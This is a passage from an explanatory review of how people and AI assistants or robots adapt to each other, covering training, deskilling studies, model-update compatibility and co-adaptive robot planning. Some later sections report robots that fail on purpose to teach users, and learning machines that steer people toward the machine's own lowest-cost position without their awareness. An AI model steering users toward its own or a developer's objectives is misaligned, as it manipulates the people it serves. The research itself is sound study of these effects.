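In the continued-tuning group, the total saving was 39.3%. Of this, 10 points were present on the first day, training added 20.6, and customisation added 8.7, so training accounts for about half and customisation for just under a quarter. These shares are approximate because the first-day figure is an average over all 15 participants while the others come from five, and because the researchers measured the effect of customisation only after people had trained.

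According to Stanford University's *Stanford exoskeleton research demonstrates the importance of training*, two hours of practice is about five miles of walking, and Collins expects buyers of a commercial device to walk that far in their first week. Few laboratory studies last two hours. In the Overcooked studies, the longest sessions with one agent lasted less than a fifth of the time the exoskeleton users needed, although people may well learn to cook with a partner in a game more quickly.

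### Why a setting that suits a beginner stops suiting them

The algorithm tuned four settings. Three controlled the timing of the push at the ankle and settled within about two rounds of tuning, or 36 minutes. The fourth controlled the greatest force, measured as torque per kilogram of body weight, and never settled. Its standard value was 0.54 newton-metres per kilogram. After 20 rounds, the average tuned value had reached 0.68, and the fitted curve would level off only at 1.02. Based on that curve, reaching this level would take about 106 rounds, or 32 hours of tuning, though this is a long extrapolation from five people.

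At first, participants thought even the standard setting pushed too hard, but by the end they were more comfortable with it. They may have grown stronger in the right places, and they may also have become used to the timing.

Suppose a designer finds the force that helps a beginner most and fixes the device at that level. The setting is correct when tested, but as the wearer improves, a stronger push would help more. The device never provides that push, so the wearer cannot adapt to it. Starting at a force of 1.02 would probably fail too, because beginners often cannot tolerate that much. The help has to increase with the person's skill. An assistant that is a best response to newcomers has the same limitation, even if its human model describes them accurately.

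The walkers' progress also shows that the amount of work a device does can be a poor measure of how much it helps. The force pattern of the standard setting never changed, but as participants learned, they took less mechanical power from the motors and saved more energy. Judged by the work it did, the exoskeleton would have seemed to become less useful. The same could happen with an assistant judged by its share of the finished task, such as the share of blocks it places in a Minecraft house.

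### Learning when the assistant is wrong

Someone who takes advice from a machine needs to know when to ignore it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the rule that separates a system's correct answers from its mistakes its error boundary, and the user's idea of that rule their mental model. They studied how people learn the error boundary in a game set on an assembly line. For each object, an AI system called Marvin recommended whether to label it defective. The player could accept the recommendation or press a button that worked out the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, while pressing the button earned nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so players could not learn to spot defects themselves and could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

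For one player, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. The player first lost money on a small red circle and learned to overrule Marvin on those. They then made several mistakes on small blue circles before learning about those too. After another mistake on a small red circle, they realised that colour did not matter. From about round 45 they made far fewer mistakes.

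Players earned more when the error boundary was simple. They did worse when Marvin failed on two separate kinds of object instead of one, and generally when objects had more features. Random errors were harder still. When Marvin was always right outside the problem area and usually but not always wrong inside it, more players made the right choice as the game went on. When it was wrong 85% of the time inside the area and 15% of the time outside, the share of players choosing correctly stayed near 50%.

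The payoffs may partly explain that failure. Accepting is worthwhile only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time, since one mistake cancels four correct answers. Outside the problem area it was right 85% of the time, so accepting earned just 1 cent on average, which gave players little reason to work out the rule. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude careless work, so those who remained may have learned faster than people in general.

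### When a better model makes the team worse

Once users know an assistant's error boundary, an update can make that knowledge wrong. In a companion paper on updates, also from 2019, Bansal and colleagues measured this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both the old and the new model get right / cases that the old model gets right

A compatibility score of 100% means that a model update introduces no new mistakes. One study found that an update with low compatibility can hurt the joint performance of person and machine, even when the new model is more accurate.

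Suppose, for example, that 20 of every 100 objects in the assembly-line game are small circles, and the old Marvin is wrong about exactly those. An experienced player accepts the other 80 recommendations and earns 320 cents. Two possible updates to Marvin are each right 90% of the time. Update A is still wrong about 10 of the small circles, while update B is right about all of them but wrong about 10 objects of another kind.

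| Version of Marvin | Accuracy | Compatibility | Earnings per 100 objects with old habits | Earnings after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | – | 320 cents | – |
| Update A | 90% | 100% | 320 cents | 360 cents |
| Update B | 90% | 87.5% | 120 cents | 360 cents |

With update B, a player who keeps the old habits accepts 70 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones, so their earnings fall by almost two thirds. They gain nothing from the improvement on small circles, because they still overrule Marvin on those. If they then learn the new error boundary, they earn 40 cents more per 100 objects than with the old version. At that rate, they need 500 objects to make up what they lost on 100 objects by keeping the old habits.

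A fixed human model would misjudge update B whether it had the old habits or the new ones. It would show the update always losing money in the first case and always making money in the second. Whether the developer should release the update depends on how long people take to relearn and how long they will keep using it.

Developers can make updates more compatible by adding a penalty during training for mistakes in cases the old model got right. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) builds on the method by fitting the update to each user, aiming to lose less accuracy for the same compatibility. For example, a doctor who sees only elderly patients would not be affected by new errors in children's cases.

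The compatibility score counts cases, but people may not judge an AI separately on each kind of case. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who moved to a new task carried over their expectations of the AI from the previous task, even though its reliability on that task was a poor guide to its reliability on the new one. After an update, a few new errors in one area could therefore reduce people's trust in areas that hadn't changed, and an improvement in one area could make them trust the AI too much elsewhere.

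Users also object to updates for reasons unrelated to error rates. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) analysed Reddit discussions of new chatbot releases and found that people treated the releases as changes to a familiar system, which affected their trust and even their emotional attachment. It recommends keeping established models available during a transition, where possible. This would also give people time to learn the new model before they have to rely on it.

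### How often do researchers look for adaptation?

Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works on AI systems that adapt to people or work closely with them, and recorded who adapted to whom:

| Who adapts | Works |
|---|---|
| Nobody (a single-shot design) | 23 |
| The AI to the person | 8 |
| The person to the AI | 12 |
| Both to each other | 7 |

Only 11 of the 50 works observed people for more than one episode. So at least 16 of the 27 works with some adaptation studied it within a single episode, which is too short to detect slower changes such as a loss of skill.

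Moghaddam and Alipour started with 124 candidates and stopped searching once new works no longer added categories to their scheme, so the 50 works are not a random sample, and the counts describe only that collection. Because they were looking for adaptive systems, adaptation is probably more common in their collection than in research on AI assistants generally. They call for tests that keep the same partners together over repeated episodes and compare the pair's results each time with what the better partner achieves alone.

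## How does longer use change people's reliance and skill?

People who practise with an assistant usually get better at using it, but they may also check its work less, put in less effort, or get worse at doing the task alone. Each of these changes the human policy that the assistant was trained to complement.

Reliance is how readily a person uses the assistant's output, for example how often they accept a suggestion or ask for one. Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong. Unaided skill is how well the person does with no help. Reliance and unaided skill can change separately. An editor who stops reading suggested corrections closely is over-relying on them, but may still spot every mistake when asked to look.

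A drop in performance when an assistant is removed does not necessarily mean that a person has lost skill. Suppose someone solves 60% of problems alone and 90% with an assistant, and a year later still solves 60% alone. Taking the assistant away lowers their score by 30 points, but they have lost no skill. If similar people who practised without an assistant now solve 75% alone, however, the person has missed out on 15 points of learning. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls the 30-point drop the tool-removal cost and the 15-point gap the epistemic transfer effect. Measuring the epistemic transfer effect requires a comparison group and a delayed test on new material, and few of the studies below had both.

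### Doctors with and without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked only at procedures that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, comparing the three months before the software arrived with the three months after.

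The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, in procedures done without AI, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the procedures were not randomly assigned, so the season or a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop. For example, if higher-risk patients tended to get the AI-assisted procedures, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find.

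*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The study measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
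| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did significantly better with AI. Neither group's rate of finding polyps without AI differed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding figure in the Polish study was 0.69, so a lasting drop of that size looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible.

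Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when their unaided results fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, perhaps because they mostly ignored it, which would have given it little chance to weaken their skill. For the less experienced doctors, an average of about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden a loss.

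Other colonoscopy studies have found gains. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, and doctors who were already good at it improved faster. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI detection did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. That study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences between them could explain the result.

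### Less practice and less effort

Randomised experiments rule out more alternative explanations, but most are short. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI help.

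The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.010) and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice.

Since Trio was new to everyone, the experiment measured skill that people failed to gain, not skill they lost. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it says nothing about what either group remembered a month later. Within the AI group, scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

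| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

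The groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) also measured effort in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first of three experiments, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had an assistant that already had the answers. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, but wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping was a sign of giving up. The table shows the results on the final three problems.

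| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI / never had AI | Skipped: had AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

All the differences are significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. In all, they excluded 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. When they instead used a pretest taken without AI, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6.

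In that second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly asked for answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems. Those who had mostly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but again the AI users had chosen how to use the assistant.

These effects appeared after 10 to 15 minutes of use, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant. Some participants may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant, and their pay did not depend on their answers. Nobody knows whether the effects would have lasted until the next day.

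### Asking for more help over three months

Reliance grew during a longer trial. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes an experiment by Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani with more than 200 students in chess clubs. All the students received automatic tips at important moments in their games. One randomly chosen group could also ask for help at any time, including asking for the best next move.

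These students used the extra help sparingly at first. By the end of three months, they were asking for the best move every three or four moves, although they said in interviews that they knew this was bad for their learning. Their performance improved by 30%, compared with 64% for students who had only the automatic tips, and the gap remained in tests weeks after training ended.

This is the clearest evidence here of a human policy changing through use. A human model based on the students' first games would have greatly underestimated how often the same students asked for help three months later. But the trial compared two ways of offering AI help, and both groups improved, so it does not show that AI help is worse than none.

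Studies of everyday use cover longer periods but are harder to interpret. Trattner cites an analysis by Strömberg and colleagues of 26,811 Chinese secondary school students over 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The students chose whether to adopt it, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how they would have scored without it.

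*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use in practice records were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who appeared on the rosters of two major international competitions. Among newer users who reached one of those competitions, a shift towards AI use was associated with better results without AI. The paper's explanation is that qualifying selects people who use AI to support their practice and excludes those who use it to avoid practising.

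Experiments have also found gains. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in which AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class. In a school mathematics experiment that Trattner describes, unrestricted AI lowered students' later results without AI, but a version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm. Time spent with AI is therefore a poor predictor of skill unless one also knows what the person was doing.

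### When people start to judge as the AI does

People can also pick up an assistant's errors and repeat them in their own judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sad, but the first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time.

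Another 50 people then judged 300 sets with this network. For each set they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Their first answers were "more sad" about 50% of the time before they worked with the network and 61% of the time in the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such shift.

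Working with an accurate AI can also improve people's own judgment. In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. With an algorithm that was always correct, the average error in their first estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, a bigger improvement than with a biased or noisy algorithm. The biased algorithm influenced people as much as the accurate one, but they thought it had influenced them less. Users' own reports may therefore understate how much a biased assistant has affected them.

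In both tasks the AI was still taking part when Glickman and Sharot measured these changes. They did not test whether the changes lasted.

When Glickman and Sharot trained their network on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time, because the faces gave no clue to the label and the more common answer was always the best guess. A human model that always takes the likeliest action can likewise turn a slight tendency into something it does every time. One that samples from its predicted probabilities would keep a 53% tendency at about 53%.

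Learning from an AI can make a person more accurate and still make the pair worse. Moghaddam and Alipour cite work by Fügener and colleagues on the risk that repeated AI advice erodes the unique knowledge that lets a person complement the AI. Suppose an AI misses 10% of faults and an inspector misses 30%, independently of each other. If either one can raise the alarm, together they miss only 3%. After years of working with the AI, the inspector also misses only 10%, but these are the same faults that the AI misses. The pair now misses 10% instead of 3%, though a test of the inspector's unaided skill would show only improvement.

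### What if the assistant is always there?

Losing unaided skill probably matters little for tasks where the assistant is almost never wrong and rarely unavailable. Few people regret being slower at long division because they own a calculator. The loss matters more when a person's job is to catch the assistant's mistakes, because that takes skill even when the assistant is available. Shen and Tamkin found their largest gap in this ability to catch mistakes.

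Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that uses both an automated checker and human reviewers, and decides how much practice to give the reviewers. The better the checker, the less an extra unit of human skill adds while it is working, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their numerical example, the organisation with the best checker stops routine practice altogether:

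| | Less informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The better checker raises error detection by 12.5 points while it works and lowers it by 53.5 points when it fails. On these figures, the organisation would detect fewer errors overall only if the checker were out of action more than about 19% of the time. The true threshold is higher, because reviewers start to rebuild their skill once the checker fails. Letting skill decline can therefore be reasonable on average, but the average is the wrong measure if a single missed error could be disastrous or if errors are more likely during an outage.

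Retraining people after the checker fails comes too late for the first errors. If reviewers lose 10% of their skill per period and new training takes four periods to work, they need to start with 37% more skill than the minimum, since 1 / 0.9³ is about 1.37. Some industries require regular practice instead. A US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

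Gan and Gan's figures are illustrative, not measurements from a real organisation. Their model assumes that managers foresee the loss of skill and accept it. Real managers may not notice it, particularly if they only measure how well people do with the assistant.

### Training for users who no longer exist

When using an assistant changes people, a human model built from those who have never used one gives a wrong forecast of the score and also leads the assistant to choose behaviour that suits only beginners.

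Suppose a correct suggestion earns 1 point, and a wrong one costs 4 points if the user misses the mistake and nothing if they catch it. If the assistant is right with probability p and the user catches a share c of its mistakes, showing a suggestion earns on average:

p − 4 · (1 − p) · (1 − c)

The careful new user from the earlier example catches 80% of mistakes, so a suggestion is worth showing if p, its chance of being right, is above 0.44. Once the user catches only 30%, p has to be above 0.74. An assistant trained with the careful user will still show suggestions that have a 50% chance of being right. Each of these earns 0.1 points on average at first, but loses 0.9 points on average once the user catches only 30% of mistakes.

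Training also doesn't reward the assistant for protecting people's skill. The joint return counts only rewards earned while the assistant is present, and in most simulations the assistant is always present. Training therefore doesn't penalize a habit of giving complete answers, even if that habit would leave a real user unable to do the task during an outage.

New data from people working without AI is hard to collect. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants in the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the second, despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings. Data that a developer believes came from unaided people may already include work done by AI.

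Records of real use avoid that problem, but they show what people did, not what they could still do alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that large datasets of AI use contain millions of observations but no learning outcomes, while the experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. A simulated user trained on such records could learn that experienced users accept more suggestions, but not whether they checked those suggestions or would still recognise a bad one.

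## Can an assistant plan for a person who adapts?

One way to avoid training an assistant for outdated user behavior is to give the human model a rule for how people change. The assistant can then choose an action partly for its effect on what the person will do later. Researchers call this co-adaptation, co-learning or mutual adaptation. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews 77 reports on the subject and notes that studies use these terms inconsistently.

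### A person who may switch

Suppose a robot and a person are carrying a table out of a room. They can turn it so that the robot faces either the door or back into the room. Facing the door is better because the robot's sensors point forwards, but the person doesn't know this. If the two turn in opposite directions, the table stays where it is.

Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues used this task in 2016 to introduce the bounded-memory adaptation model. In the model, the person follows one way of doing the task at a time. They look back over the last k steps, work out which way the robot is following, and may switch to it. If α is the person's adaptability, the probability that they follow way v at the next step is:

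- α, if v is the robot's way;
- 1 − α, if v is the person's current way;
- 0, for any other way.

These probabilities apply when the two disagree. The limit of k steps reflects the idea that people lack the time and memory to consider everything that has happened.

Sometimes the person can't tell which way the robot is following. They then have to infer it from its recent actions:

P(robot follows v | last k steps) ∝ Π P(robot's action | v, robot's position), multiplying over those k steps

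The chance of switching to v becomes α times this probability. For example, if a robot arm moves straight ahead between two bottles, the person may think it equally likely to be heading for either one. Someone with an adaptability of 0.75 then switches with probability of only 0.375.

If α is 0, the person never adapts. If α is 1, the person will switch to the robot's way after one disagreement, so the robot should always insist on the better way.

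### How the robot tests a person

In the earlier example with conventions X and Y, we knew the probability of a switch, but a robot that meets a new person has to estimate it. The planning problem is again a POMDP, with the person's adaptability as part of the hidden state, and the robot can learn about that adaptability from how the person responds to each disagreement.

Suppose the robot considers five values of α equally likely: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It then expects a 50% chance that the person will switch. If they refuse, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α, which rules out 1 and makes the low values more likely. The expected chance of a switch falls to 25%, then to 17% after a second refusal and 12% after a third.

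Whether another test is worthwhile depends on the rewards and how much delay reduces them. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), the better way of turning the table earns 20, the worse way earns 15, and each step of delay reduces the reward by 10%. In a simplified version, giving way at once earns the robot 15. Holding out for one more step earns 18 if the person switches, or 13.5 if they refuse and the robot then gives way. Holding out is therefore better when the chance of a switch is above one third. With the beliefs above, the robot would hold out once and then give way.

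The policy with the highest expected reward already includes testing the person, because what the robot learns from a disagreement helps it choose its next action.

### The table-carrying experiment

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this online with 151 people, who chose which way to turn the table and watched videos of the result. The table started slightly turned towards the worse position, which encouraged people to choose it. When the robot communicated only by turning the table, 60% of participants switched to the better direction.

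The researchers also tested robots that could speak, including one that could give commands such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise". Its model of the person included a second hidden number, compliance, which is the probability that the person follows a command. All the participants who worked with this robot ended up turning the table the better way. On average, they trusted it about as much as participants trusted the silent robot, with a difference of no more than half a point on a five-point scale.

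Another robot could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task". 79% of participants adapted to this robot, which was not significantly more than with the silent robot, and the study could not show that participants kept their trust in it. Some participants doubted that the robot knew the best way. In a follow-up study without the words "I think", the figure was 90%, but this difference wasn't significant either.

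If an assistant can speak, a plain request may therefore work better than repeated disagreement. However, this was a video task with little at stake, and participants had no strong reason to refuse.

The researchers set the robot's starting beliefs by estimating each earlier participant's adaptability as the number of switches divided by the number of disagreements. Someone who gave in at the third disagreement would score one third. The robot that claimed to know best also had a table, estimated from data, of how its claim changed people's adaptability. People who were fairly adaptable became very adaptable, while some stubborn people stayed stubborn. In this version, adaptability can change during the task, but the same table describes the change for everyone.

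### Steering a robot arm

When two people carry a table, a stubborn partner can stop it from moving, but a user who steers a robot arm with a joystick can't stop the arm this way, because only the robot's movements affect the world. A robot designed only to complete the task would ignore the joystick.

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) therefore penalized disagreement. A robot arm earned 11 points for picking up the better of two bottles and 10 for the other, and it lost up to 0.32 points for every step on which it seemed to be heading for a different bottle from the user's. At the maximum penalty, the extra point for the better bottle offsets about three steps of disagreement. The robot had to estimate how adaptable the user was and, because joystick movements are imprecise, which bottle they were aiming for. In simulation, it gave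 way to a user who never adapted and led an adaptable one to the better bottle.

In the experiment, 51 participants each cleared the table three times with one of three robots. The adapting robot followed the policy just described. The obedient robot always helped with whichever bottle the user seemed to want, and the insistent robot always went for the better bottle.

With the adapting robot, 9 of 16 participants guided the arm to the better bottle in the last round, and 12 did so at least once. With the obedient robot, only 2 of 17 changed bottles at all. The insistent robot necessarily got the highest score, and the adapting robot scored significantly higher than the obedient one (p = 0.001).

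Participants also trusted the adapting robot significantly more than the insistent one (p = 0.010), rating it 3.9 out of 5 on average. Trust in the adapting and obedient robots did not differ significantly, though groups of 16 and 17 people are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

However, the researchers picked the "better" bottle by asking each participant which one they wanted first, then giving the other the higher reward. This was meant to imitate cases where a robot knows something the user doesn't, such as which bottle is heavier. But participants who switched were deferring to the robot, so the experiment can't show whether people would recognise a better option. If the robot had been wrong about the bottles, the same method would have led participants to the worse one.

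The penalty for disagreement is also only a rough substitute for trust. It is the same at every step and for every user, so the robot cannot represent someone who tolerates two disagreements and then stops using it. The robot also treats adaptability as constant for the whole task. That may be reasonable for three rounds with two bottles, but it would not describe the chess students who asked for more and more help over three months.

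### Failing on purpose

A person can adapt to a robot without copying it. Someone who sees a robot knock over a bin may move the bin next time and otherwise carry on as before. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models this partial adaptation. In the model, the person always chooses the best response to the robot's action according to their own beliefs about the rewards, which may be wrong. Each time the robot acts, the person learns the true rewards for that action with a fixed probability, also called α.

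In the experiment, a person and a robot clear a table together. The person puts cups in a blue bin while the robot picks up bottles. The robot doesn't know that another bin is in its way, so it may knock the blue bin off the table. It also cannot lift the farther bottle while that bottle is full of water. The shared reward is the number of objects in the bins at the end of a round:

| Robot's action | Person only clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
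|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first, people only clear the cups. If the robot tries to pick up both bottles, it fails and the pair scores 0, but the person may learn to move the bin and empty the bottle. With α = 0.9, these are the expected totals over three rounds:

- Doing nothing every time earns 6.
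- Picking up the nearer bottle every time earns 6.8.
- Trying for both bottles every time earns 7.6, although the first round earns nothing.

The best plan is therefore to fail in the first round so that people learn from it. The researchers compared this with a robot that assumed people who learned anything learned everything. That robot picked up the nearer bottle in the first round and then tried for both. It expected a total of 8.6 because it assumed that seeing it knock over a bin would also teach people about the heavy bottle. If people learn only about what they have seen, its total is 4.6.

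Sixty people took part, and the robot that failed on purpose earned 42% more than the other robot. It earned 52% more in a version where it also knew whether each person had learned, because the experimenter asked them after every round. Both gains are smaller than the 64% that the expected totals imply, partly because some participants had time to empty the bottle and did so without any lesson.

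The experiment is also a rare test of an assumed rate of adaptation. The researchers had set α at 0.9, but only 73% of participants emptied the bottle in the round after the first failure. By the third round, all of them did. By the table's figures, failing on purpose is the best plan only if α is above about 0.63. At 0.73 it would still be best, earning 6.6 on average against 6.3 for picking up the nearer bottle every time, but that margin is much smaller than the researchers had assumed.

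Planning lessons can take a lot of computation. The robot has to track which of three states each of its actions is in: not yet shown, shown but not known to be learned, or known to be learned. Ten actions give 3¹⁰ combinations, or about 59,000. The problem is much easier if the robot can observe whether the person has learned, because the best policy then never returns to teaching once a lesson has succeeded. A lesson is worth most when many rounds remain to use it, so any more valuable lesson worth the risk later would have been worth trying earlier.

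In this model, the person's beliefs change through a fixed learning process. The probability of learning is the same for every person and every action, and nobody forgets. The robot must also have access to the true rewards, which is realistic when they depend on the limits of its own motors but much less so when they depend on what a user wants.

### When both sides keep adjusting

In the models above, the robot works out a policy in advance from a description of how people adapt. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Scientific Reports, August 2025; first released in 2023) studies machines that have no such description and adjust during the interaction. The person and the machine also have different goals, so their interaction is not an assistance game.

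Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden had participants move a cursor left or right to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height was the person's cost, which depended on the cursor's position h and on a hidden number m that the machine controlled:

person's cost = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

machine's cost = m²/2 + h² − hm

Each of three groups of 20 people played against a different kind of learning machine. The table shows where theory predicts people will settle and the costs that follow from the two formulas.

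| What the machine does | Person's position, machine's number | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at −0.2 | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Reacts at once | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Estimates how the person responds, then optimises | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Experiments with its own way of reacting | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The first group played against a machine that kept moving its number in the direction that lowered its own cost. Only the speed of this adjustment varied. At a speed of zero, m stayed at −0.2, and the person's best position was also −0.2. At the highest speed, the machine always set m equal to h. The person's cost then became:

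0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096

This is lowest at h = 0.2. Participants settled close to both predicted positions, and the differences from the predictions were not significant (p = 0.20 and p = 0.49). Changing only how fast the machine learned therefore moved people from one side of the screen to the other.

When the machine's adaptation speed is zero, the pair reach the game's Nash equilibrium. At full speed, they reach a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player (here the person) leads and the other responds. People can lead without knowing it, because they try different positions, see a bar that already includes the machine's reaction, and stay at the position that works best.

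With the second group, the machine slightly changed its way of reacting between 20-second trials and measured how the person's position changed. It then calculated its best way of reacting to someone who responds like that. Over ten rounds, this moved people towards the predicted position of 0.28, although their final positions still differed significantly from it (p = 0.02). This shift lowered the person's cost and raised the machine's, so modelling the person more carefully does not necessarily lower the machine's cost.

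The third machine reacted according to the rule m = Lh. It tried two slightly different values of L and moved L in the direction that lowered its own cost. Theory predicts that it will reach L = 5/11, at which the terms 2h/15 and −22m/75 cancel and the person's best position becomes exactly 0, which is also the machine's ideal outcome. After ten rounds, people's positions were not significantly different from 0 (p = 0.07), although L had not quite reached its predicted value. People ended up where the machine's cost was lowest, even though they did as well as they could throughout and the machine never estimated what they wanted.

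*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test of learning speed with 30 people in each of several versions, including some in which people or the machine controlled two numbers at once. Faster learning by the machine again moved people from the Nash equilibrium towards the Stackelberg equilibrium. But people stayed closer to the Nash equilibrium when the screen also showed the cost at nearby positions.

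This is probably because the display was calculated as if the machine would stay still. People who move to the spot that looks best on the display ignore how the machine will react, whereas people without the display learn how it reacts by moving. Extra information can therefore make people adapt less well if it describes an assistant that doesn't respond to them.

How much of this applies to helpful assistants depends on how closely the person's and the assistant's goals match. If they shared one bowl-shaped cost function, all four outcomes in the table would be the same point at the bottom of the bowl, and the speed of learning would affect only how quickly the pair got there. When the goals differ slightly, for example because a developer also rewards short replies or frequent use, how fast an assistant personalises itself can affect the behaviour its users settle into.

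The person's goal stays fixed in these games because the experimenters set it, but a real assistant has to estimate it. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot does this while helping people with wrist movements. Twenty participants alternated between two-minute trials with help and one-minute trials without it. In the example the paper shows, the robot's estimate of the person's cost function (the formula that represents their goals) settled in about 20 seconds. That is fast enough to follow changes between sessions, if the person's goals still fit the kind of formula the robot is estimating.

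### Learning the pattern of change from data

All these methods depend on researchers to write down how people change. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, had the agent learn it instead. A neural network reads the record of one encounter, τᵢ, and compresses it into a short list of numbers, zᵢ₊₁, which describes the strategy the partner is likely to use in the next encounter:

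zᵢ₊₁ = E(τᵢ)

To make these numbers useful, a second network learns to predict from them what will happen in the next encounter. The agent's policy depends on the current state and z. It maximises reward over a whole series of encounters, so it may give up some reward now to lead the partner to a strategy that brings more reward later. Nobody has to name the strategies or specify how adaptable the partner is.

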